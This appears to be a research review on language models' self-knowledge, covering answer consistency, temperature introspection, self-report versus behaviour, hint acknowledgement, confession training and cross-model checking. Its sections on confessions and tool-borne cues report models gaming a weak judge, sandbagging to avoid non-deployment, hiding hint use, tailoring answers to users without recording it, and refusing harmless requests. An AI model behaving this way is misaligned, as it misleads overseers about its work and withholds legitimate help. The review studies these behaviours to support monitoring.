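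*Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as listing the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout.

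The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When passing a family of variants required a correct answer to every variant on every repeat, they passed 85.8 percent of families on average, and the best model passed 92.4 percent. They were right at least once in every family, so they had the ability but did not always use it. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

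These errors clustered in particular families. If each prompt ran four times, a family required 16 right answers, and independent errors at a rate of 3 percent would have caused 39 percent of the families to fail. The best models failed only about 14 percent. Kelly and colleagues also chose their original questions because at least one of five models had got them wrong in four tries, so easy questions in general should give more stable results.

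Models can be more consistent than people on questions about values. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer across paraphrases of a question about 85 percent of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90 percent of the time, and eight others always did. This consistency is a problem for anyone who uses a model to simulate people, because the simulated answers vary too little.

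### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can vary their answers on request. They made 200 separate calls to GPT-4o for each task, at a temperature of 1. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When the range was 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of calls. Asked to flip a coin, it answered heads in 85 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 percent of calls.

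Stating the desired probabilities didn't help. When the prompt asked for A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, the model answered A every time. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, its answer switched to B. The instruction affected the answer, but the model always gave the likelier option.

The error is measured as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For example, a model that always answers A when the target is 70% A and 30% B has an error of 0.3. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model produced one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in a single call. The error stayed at 0.43 or more with each of six changes to the prompt and with a step-by-step sampling procedure.

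Raising the temperature can't solve the problem either. On some tasks, the favoured option scored more than 14 points above the next one, which means odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1. Turning a 14-point gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, and the highest setting available was 2.

The figure of 0.03 overstates the models' knowledge, because the prompts stated the target and a good description needed little more than repeating it. In a more informative test, based on real opinion surveys, the model had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 questions. Its direct descriptions had an average error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered separately as each of 100 imaginary respondents. In a smaller test with 50 calls for each combination of respondent and question, the model gave the same answer every time for 57 percent of the combinations.

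Post-training seems to make this worse. In three families of open models, the average error rose from about 0.2 in the versions with only pretraining to between 0.34 and 0.54 in the assistant versions. In another family, OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage of post-training. By contrast, a Qwen model given further pretraining on code did slightly better than its predecessor. Rewarding a single best answer could plausibly increase the error, because spreading probability over several answers then earns no extra reward.

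Newer models have the same weakness. *UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 problems, with 100 separate samples for each. A statistical test checked whether the samples could have come from the right distribution. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4's samples passed on 15.2 percent of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6's on 4.7 percent. No model exceeded 40 percent, and reasoning helped only somewhat.

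These experiments show that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still give answers that don't follow it. They don't show whether the model can recognize this mismatch, because Jang and colleagues asked it to describe the target distribution, not its own answers. If a model correctly describes a coin as 50/50, a developer could easily mistake this for a forecast of the model's next 200 answers and expect far too few heads.

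### Can a model infer its own temperature?

The temperature setting takes effect after the last layer has computed its scores, so it can influence the model's later processing only through the tokens the software picks. Comșa and Shanahan argue that this influence is enough for a minimal kind of introspection. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one, sometimes confusing the setting with body temperature. It did better when it first wrote a short sentence about elephants and then judged the setting from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "high".

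They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. Here, the temperature affected the sentence, and the model reached its answer by reasoning about that sentence. They don't require the process to be direct or private, and they compare it to theories that people understand themselves in much the same way as they understand others. Their examples illustrate the definition but don't measure accuracy, and they acknowledge that the model was sometimes wrong.

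Song and colleagues object with a thermometer example. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. If the person then says they have a fever, the report is accurate and the fever helped to cause it, but few people would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access for introspection. A model has none here, because a third party can read a sentence about elephants just as well as the model that wrote it.

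Their experiments support this, since the models judged the temperature by a sentence's style and not by the actual setting. Three of the four models also reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures) than about elephants. The comparison between models used only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Even with settings this far apart, the models did no better than chance, and the model that wrote a sentence had no advantage in judging it, either immediately or in a new conversation.

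A model that correctly infers its temperature from its text is introspecting by Comșa and Shanahan's definition but not by Song and colleagues'. This difference matters less for the results of the larger experiment, because reports that are no better than chance are not accurate enough for either definition. The poor accuracy also weakens the comparison between models. If no model can do a task, finding no advantage for the model that wrote the text doesn't rule out an advantage on an easier version, such as judging several pages of text.

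A model might have an advantage in identifying the temperature used to generate its own text. Suppose a sentence has 12 tokens, and for each one the model gives its first choice a probability of 90 percent and a single alternative 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, about 86 percent of such sentences would contain only first choices, but at 1.5 only 8 percent would. Someone who knew the model's probabilities could often tell the two settings apart from one sentence. The model computed those probabilities when it wrote the sentence, and Lindsey's prefilling test suggests that a model can sometimes compare a word in its reply with what it was about to say. The models that Song and colleagues tested apparently made no use of this evidence. Even if they had, this might not meet the researchers' definition of introspection, because an outsider could recover much of the same evidence by running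 a copy of the model on the text.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, propose an even stricter standard. A model has privileged access to a quantity only if it can reliably recover that quantity from its internal states and an observer who sees all its input and output text cannot. They explicitly include the sampling process among those states. By this standard, even an accurate guess of the temperature from odd wording doesn't count as privileged access. The distinction matters little to a developer who only wants to know the temperature, because the program that called the model has a record of it.

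### Can a model predict how much its answers vary?

Researchers have measured instability in detail but seem to have done little to test whether models can predict it. The proposal that blind spots cluster around tokenization, formatting, cost and determinism is therefore largely untested for determinism. A model that fails to infer its temperature setting may still be able to predict whether its answer will change. A model can give the same answer every time at a high temperature, as GPT-4o nearly did when Jang and colleagues asked it for random choices, and it can give different answers at a temperature of zero.

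The closest test, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), covers behaviour more generally. It compares models' predictions about themselves with how they behave, including when a user disagrees with an answer and insists on another option. When the models had details of the specific situation, the combined predictions of the other models were at least as good as a model's own. Models also answered exactly zero 72 to 75 percent of the time when asked about themselves, compared with about half the time when asked in general terms. Such answers look more like statements of policy than estimates. But changing an answer under pressure is different from changing it when the same request is repeated, so a model could predict one well and the other badly.

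Some evidence suggests that models could learn to predict their own repeatability. The models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their accuracy learned to tell how concentrated their answers were, which is close to what a developer would want to know. However, these models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so their probabilities over the options captured all the variation. In a long answer, much of the variation comes from how the text continues after an early token changes.

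A direct test would be fairly simple. A tester could ask a model how likely it is to give the same answer again, run the request 50 times, and compare the forecast with the actual rate of agreement. To check for privileged access, the tester should also give a similar model the same question and answer and ask it to predict the first model's rate of agreement. The tester could then show both models the results of five runs and ask again. If the original difficulty was only a lack of evidence, both forecasts should improve. The test would need many questions with unstable answers, because otherwise a model could score well by always predicting "the same".

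## Models' accounts of their own habits, abilities and reasons

A model needs information about its usual behaviour to predict whether it would repeat an answer. Developers also ask a model broader questions about itself, such as whether it tends to agree with users, how capable it is, or why it gave one answer rather than another. A tester can compare the replies with ratings of the model's behaviour, its test scores, or runs in which one part of the prompt has changed.

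### Questionnaires and behaviour

Many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires, and the answers often don't match the models' behaviour, possibly because psychologists wrote the questions for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, therefore wrote 300 new items about habits that differ between models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were short scenarios with four options. Contreras gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, starting a new conversation each time.

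The statement ratings fell into five groups, which Contreras treats as traits. A responsive model adapts to the user, a deferential one withholds its own judgement, a guarded one refuses ambiguous requests, a bold one is original and opinionated, and a verbose one adds preambles and offers of further help. The models described themselves consistently, with correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs.

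Contreras measured behaviour by sending each model 20 everyday requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. Three judge models rated all the responses for the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how closely the three sources agreed in ranking the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
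| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were nearly unrelated to people's ratings. Noise in the human ratings would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, so it doesn't explain the mismatch. People's ratings were most reliable for guardedness, the trait on which self-reports matched them least. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

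Counting words gives a similar result without any raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words per response, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings of verbosity. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.09 with the amount of markdown formatting, but this is weaker evidence because people's ratings of responsiveness barely correlated with markdown either (0.11).

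Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation with human ratings is 0.40, about 71 percent of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. But with 25 models, two unrelated sets of scores would show a correlation about that far from zero one time in twenty, and the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Several of the 25 also come from the same developer, so they are not fully independent. The average over all five traits is more precise, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.18.

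The form of the questions may explain part of the gap. Contreras ranked the models by their ratings of statements about themselves and by their responses to scenarios about the same habits, and the two rankings were unrelated (correlation −0.07). A model that rates statements about itself may just be imitating a person filling in a survey.

Ranking models also requires information about how they compare. A model that rates its own caution 4 out of 5 has no information about how cautious the other 24 models are, so it could describe its own habits fairly well and still be ranked incorrectly.

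### Forecasting behaviour in particular situations

*Strangers to Themselves* avoids the problem of ordering by comparing each model with itself. One of its nine tests measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objects. The model predicts these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates across subjects.

When the twelve models were given only a description of the situation, their self-forecasts had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact test questions. They did about as well (0.28) when asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave. Their self-forecasts also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27). So the self-forecasts seem to be based on a rough idea of how AI assistants behave in general.

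This result is stronger for some tests than for others. Models largely agree on which academic subjects are hard, so a model that knows how AI assistants usually perform would gain little there from also knowing its own abilities. Models differ much more in when they break the rules of a simulated customer-service job, so self-knowledge should have helped on those tests. But the models saw only the opening of each job, so they may have failed partly because a long interaction is hard to forecast.

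The correlation rose somewhat, to 0.19, when the models saw records of how often they had behaved a certain way in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The models showed no sign of knowing anything about themselves beyond what was in the records.

On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the models consistently predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points. It is therefore better to ask about AI agents in general, because the answers are about as accurate and less flattering. The larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the comparison could have missed a small one.

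### Identity and ability

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that a chat service normally places before a conversation. The models identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their tier, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. In an ordinary chat they can answer correctly because those instructions include the answer.

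The models also judged their own ability poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, even though Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. The recent models tended to underestimate themselves. Similarly, Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 claimed to know only half as many facts as it could pick out correctly.

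Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes mainly from text about earlier models, and that its own successes during training have little effect on it. This is compatible with the flattering predictions models made about themselves in *Strangers to Themselves*, where they also predicted higher test scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model may think it is better than the typical assistant and still have an outdated idea of what a typical assistant can do.

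Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date, which anyone with the same information could have inferred.

If models misjudge their ability only because the evidence lies outside the text, these tests should have helped more. The models could have set themselves hard problems and checked whether they solved them. Perhaps they chose uninformative tests, or gave the results too little weight. Variengien describes the findings as quick experimental results, so they are more a reason to run a larger experiment than an established fact about current models.

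A developer can easily check which model is running, because the calling program has a record of which one it called. Finding out whether the model can do a task requires testing it on that task. Without such a test, an agent that decides for itself whether to attempt a job or pass it on may refuse work it could do.

### Habits that models acquired in training

Other researchers have reported more success. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tell me about yourself* that models are aware of behaviours they have learned. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) developed an experiment that can test this with precise numbers, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated and extended it in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*.

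They trained models to choose between products on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character had a hidden set of preferences, made up of random weights on five features of a product. A product's value to the character is

U = Σᵢ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where xᵢ is the product's value on feature i, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of that feature's range, and pᵢ is the weight. Suppose a character buying a washing machine has a weight of −60 on price, which ranges from $200 to $1,000, and −20 on noise, which ranges from 40 to 80 decibels. If the other features are equal, a machine that costs $400 and makes 70 decibels of noise scores −30, and one that costs $600 and makes 50 decibels scores −35. The character should choose the first.

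The models saw pairs of products and the right choices, but not the weights. Atkinson and colleagues then estimated each model's weights from its choices and, in a separate conversation, asked the model to state the weights as numbers. The model could not guess the weights from common sense because they were random, and it could not work them out from its earlier choices because those were in a different conversation.

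Early in training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already matched the characters' preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it acted on. Later in training, the correlation for its choices was 0.92 and the correlation between its stated and actual weights was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe the preferences. Smaller Qwen models given the same kind of training learned to choose just as well but never learned to describe their choices. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between stated and actual weights ended up negative, so their descriptions were worse than random ones.

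How accurately a model describes its preferences seems to depend on which layers store them. Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer and found that the version that described itself accurately relied on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate version did. They suggest that the information has to be present early enough for later layers to put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, and it described its preferences much better than when they trained all 40.

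They also compared the parts of the trained model that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for describing, using 32 pairs of accurate and inaccurate models. The overlap averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This is evidence of what Lindsey calls grounding, meaning that the description depends on the state it describes.

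*Strangers to Themselves* offers one possible explanation for why these models succeed where those in the questionnaire studies fail. A model has to compute some things to answer, while others exist only as a pattern across many answers. A model choosing a washing machine must use its weight on price every time, so that weight is available to report. But a model that gives in to a user's objection doesn't compute how often it gives in to objections. The same distinction would also explain why models had some success predicting single answers.

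The invented preferences also had no moral significance. There is no advantage in claiming that a character cares more about noise than price, whereas post-training gives a model many examples of assistants that describe themselves as careful and helpful. The characters' preferences are also narrower than a model's own habits. A model that can state what Gregor Samsa wants from a washing machine has learned something about its choices on his behalf, but it may still be unable to describe its own tendency to flatter users.

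*Strangers to Themselves* trained four models directly on records of their own behaviour. They became better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described the models as they had been before training. The improvement did not carry over to other kinds of behaviour.

### Whether a model reports what changed its answer

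A model's explanations of its reasons are harder to check, because a plausible reason is not always the real one. In a hint experiment, the tester supplies a reason and so knows it in advance. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the tester checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

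Chen and colleagues (2025, not the team behind *The Self-Correction Illusion*) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. Five of the six kinds were text, and these changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning from those runs and judged that 69.7 percent acknowledged the hint's influence. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

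| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by a looser check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
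| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The looser check first searched the reasoning for key phrases, and asked a panel of models only when it found none. The two checks differed most on the professor's opinion, which the reasoning nearly always mentioned but, in Claude's judgement, often didn't present as a reason for the answer. A rate of acknowledgement therefore means little without a definition of what counts as acknowledgement.

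DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the rise since 2025 doesn't show that models have become more open about their reasons.

Some of the unacknowledged changes may also be unrelated to the hint, since a model can change its answer between identical requests. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers changed to match it. If about that many changes would have happened without a hint, they could make up more than a quarter of the 650 in the table's first row, but only about 6 percent of the 3,232 in the last.

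A model could read the prompt perfectly and still miss a hint's influence, because the prompt doesn't show what the model would have answered without the hint. The reasoning sometimes shows the change, for example when the model works out one answer and then switches to the one the hint suggests. But if the hint affects which argument the model produces first, there is no earlier answer to compare with. In an experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent, possibly because a helpful hint agrees with the model's own working and so nothing in the reasoning draws attention to it.

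Users often see only the final answer, which usually doesn't mention the hint. A search for key words found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces and 28.6 percent of the final answers. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them to select one answer, so they may have left out the hint because their replies were short.

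### Cues that arrive through a tool

Agents get much of their information from files, emails and search results, not from the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of information affects what models mention in their reasoning. In one scenario, the question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contained evidence of the user's political views. The evidence was either a plain summary of those views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call.

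Gema and colleagues measured how often a model's reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer when the answer took the side the user would prefer. For all 15 open models, this was less common when the evidence about the user came from a tool rather than the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer the user's views. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

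What matters most to someone monitoring an agent is how often it tailors an answer without recording the decision. If F is the share of answers that follow the user's views and V is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then

unrecorded tailoring = F × (1 − V)

If half of all answers are tailored to the user's views, and the share of those in which the tailoring is recorded falls from 80 to 30 percent, then answers with unrecorded tailoring rise from 10 to 35 percent of the total.

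An answer can match the user's views by coincidence, so some of these cases may not be tailoring. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by using only scenarios where the model took no firm position without the evidence. Coincidence also doesn't easily explain the gap between the two sources, because the text was identical and the answers followed it about equally often with both sources.

Whether the evidence is in the text does not explain the gap either. As with Tsui's planted errors, the same words had a different effect when they appeared in a different role. Instructions in the prompt gave limited help. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because the models recorded fewer of the decisions they based on the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning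 did not reliably help.

### Confessing to misconduct

A model may have all the information it needs to report that it took a forbidden shortcut and still not report it. Young describes a result from Chen and colleagues, in which training rewarded models for exploiting hints. The models exploited hints more, but mentioned doing so in less than 2 percent of their reasoning. Training rewarded the result and gave them no reason to disclose how they got it.

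OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to give models a reason to report their own failures honestly. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a separate report, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and names any doubts or difficult decisions. During training, a second model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting that it cheated.

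OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all runs. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke an instruction. That share would be about 9 percent if it did so in half of the runs, and 44 percent if it did so in a tenth of them.

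The figure also doesn't cover false alarms. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up from OpenAI, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that when no misconduct had occurred, the model usually either said correctly that it had behaved well or didn't mention misconduct, even before the training. The training mainly affected reports of real misconduct, making the model more likely to state plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction and less likely to say that it was unsure.

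In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to reward both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted this. Meanwhile, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its failures. Its confessions were also accurate when it had kept to the word counts, so it wasn't simply confessing every time.

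Barak and colleagues explain this by the relative difficulty of the two tasks. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming problem has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, and a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge, so training will favour the trick. In the confession, the model can easily point to the trick, and the judge can easily confirm it. Honesty then earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more often than a false denial.

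The same explanation predicts which violations will go unreported. A model can report a trick it knows it used, but it can't report a misread instruction if it hasn't noticed the misreading. OpenAI found that in almost all the missed violations, the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. So training for honesty helps when a model can detect a failure but doesn't report it, and does little for ordinary errors that the model can't detect.

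Confessions are also less complete about motives than about acts. In one test, the model read that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, its confessions on this test appeared to get worse. Barak and colleagues read the confessions marked as failures and found that in most of them the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit. The judge failed these confessions because it required the motive, but many would be enough for a developer who only needs to know that the answers were deliberately wrong.

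This weakness also appeared when they gave a monitoring model either the confession or the written reasoning and asked it to detect the influence of a hint or a bias. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. Being influenced by a hint doesn't necessarily violate an instruction, so a confession organised around instructions may not cover it. For the same reason, Barak and colleagues warn that a model might confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

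Barak and colleagues also suggest that privileged access may help a model to confess. The confessions worked even when the model had answered without written reasoning. This fits their suggestion, but the answer alone could also have revealed the misconduct. They hope to find out whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own answers than for another model's.

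## What changes when a different model does the checking

Jin and colleagues found that, on medical images, each small model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than comparable wrong answers from other models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if privileged access made a model a better judge of its own work. Vendors now build review by a second model into coding assistants. It is hard to establish whether this helps, and why, because changing the reviewer usually changes several things at once.

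### What a second model brings

A second model has a fresh context, because it took no part in the conversation that produced the work. It also has different weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. It may have learned from different training data, and it may be more capable. A team that needs only a fresh context can get one by starting a new conversation with the same model, without paying a second vendor.

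Context is easier to isolate than weights, training data or ability. Khullar and colleagues isolated it by moving a model's review of its own patches to a new conversation, where its ratings improved. Two models from the same family have different weights but share much of their training data. They usually also differ in size, and therefore in ability. Models from different developers typically differ in weights, training data and ability.

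### Checking within and across families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks of logic, maths and knowledge. Each model solved the problems, then judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families. When judging, it saw only the problem and the answer.

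To measure how useful a checker is, Lu and colleagues imagine that a model keeps answering a question until the checker accepts an answer. If the model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the improvement is

gain = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and the checker accepts 90 percent of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 60 percent of the wrong ones, 69 percent of accepted answers are right, a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 30 percent of the wrong ones, the gain is 22 points. In trials with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, the formula behind these figures predicted the actual improvement well.

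Checking helped least when models checked their own answers, somewhat more when the checker was another model from the same family, and most when it was from a different family. More accurate models gained no more from checking themselves than weaker ones did. The more accurate models accepted more of the wrong answers that came from themselves or their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

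Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that turns texts into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions more closely resembled their own, whether or not the two models came from the same model family.

The comparison keeps the context the same but does not separate the effects of weights or training data from those of ability. When a strong model checks its own work, all the errors come from a strong model and tend to be hard to spot, whereas many of the errors it checks in other families come from weaker models. A strong solver also has less room to improve, since a model that is right 95 percent of the time can gain at most 5 points. Even similarity may partly reflect ability, because two models that solve most problems will often write similar solutions.

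Jin and colleagues adjusted for how believable each model's errors were and still found that models favoured their own. So the bias is probably real, but the figures from Lu and colleagues don't show how much a team would gain by switching to an equally capable model from another family.

In two Qwen families, reasoning training lowered the gain from self-checking and raised the gain from checking other families. This may be because the trained models had already checked their answers. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error left in a Qwen3 answer has therefore usually survived one check by the same model. The trained models were also much better solvers, so their remaining errors were probably harder to catch.

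Checking produced larger gains on maths, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A reader can test a completed Sudoku against the rules, but confirming a fact requires much the same knowledge as supplying it, so a second model helps with facts only when it knows something the first doesn't.

### Does a model recognise its own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output too highly. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models used as judges recognise and favour their own text. If recognition caused the bias, a team could remove the bias by disguising who wrote the text, for example by having another model rephrase it.

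Other results suggest that recognition is not necessary. The bias that Lu and colleagues measured extends to models that merely produce similar solutions, and Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a text made little difference. A model that believes a false statement will accept it from any author. Rephrasing the answer or moving it to a new conversation leaves the false statement in place.

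### Two reviews of the same work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026; not the Song who wrote on privileged access) compared two reviews by the same model with reviews by two different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each text, 150 in all. Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash then reviewed the texts under ten conditions, in 900 sessions.

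In the table, a planted error counts as found if at least one of the two reviews found it. One of the GPT-5.4 sessions failed, so comparisons that use two GPT-5.4 reviews cover 29 texts.

| Two reviews, each in a new session | All 30 texts | 29 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) | – |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice | – | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

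The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two Opus reviews, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 22. But a single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews together. Using GPT-5.4 twice would have given most of the improvement without mixing models. The mixed pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews was 4 points, with an interval from −2 to 10, so the experiment can't show that mixing models helped. GPT-5.4 may simply have been better at finding these errors.

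Results from weaker reviewers support the same conclusion. Song scored individual reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3 percent, Opus in a new session 28.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24.0 percent. Flash scored no higher than Opus despite having different weights and training data. After Song corrected for the number of comparisons with Opus, neither GPT-5.4 nor Flash differed significantly from it, and the difference between GPT-5.4 and Flash would not be significant after such a correction either.

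A fresh context made little difference. Opus scored 27.1 percent when it reviewed a text in the conversation that had produced it and 28.6 percent in a new session, though the two conditions also differed in whether it saw the original request. The errors were planted, which may hide part of the effect, since Khullar and colleagues found models much less lenient towards text from another source. Asking for a second review in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7 percent, the only result significantly worse than a new session.

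Opus scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code, 40.7 percent to 37.2, but lower on tutorials, 24.5 percent to 42.1. On tutorials, all six conditions with an outside model beat all four with Opus. Different training data also caused false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the outside models' 1,995 false alarms to those models' own gaps or assumptions, and 136 of the 187 were complaints that a real feature or tool did not exist.

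The headline figure may be unreliable. Song checked the records before the analysis and found no raw output for any of the 360 Opus sessions. In one set of reviews, 92 percent of the complaints appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so Song excluded that set. The other sets remain unverified. The 42.7 percent also includes Opus's best run, which found 56 errors, while its other two runs found 37 and 29. Across the other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7 and 56.7 percent of the errors, and pairs of Opus reviews found between 30.0 and 42.7 percent.

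The scoring program may have favoured GPT-5.4. It compared the words of each complaint with a Korean description of the error, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main run were in English. The program could also match a complaint by its line number, so it would not have missed every complaint written in English.

### Errors that models share

Two reviewers complement each other only as far as they miss different things. In Song's main comparison, Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their successes had been independent, the share found by at least one would have been

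0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 = 0.641

Together, the two models found 56.7 percent of the errors. Both missed the other 65, about 11 more than expected if their misses were independent. Misses can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common, because some errors are hard for any reader to find. Whatever the cause, the second review catches fewer errors than someone assuming independence would expect.

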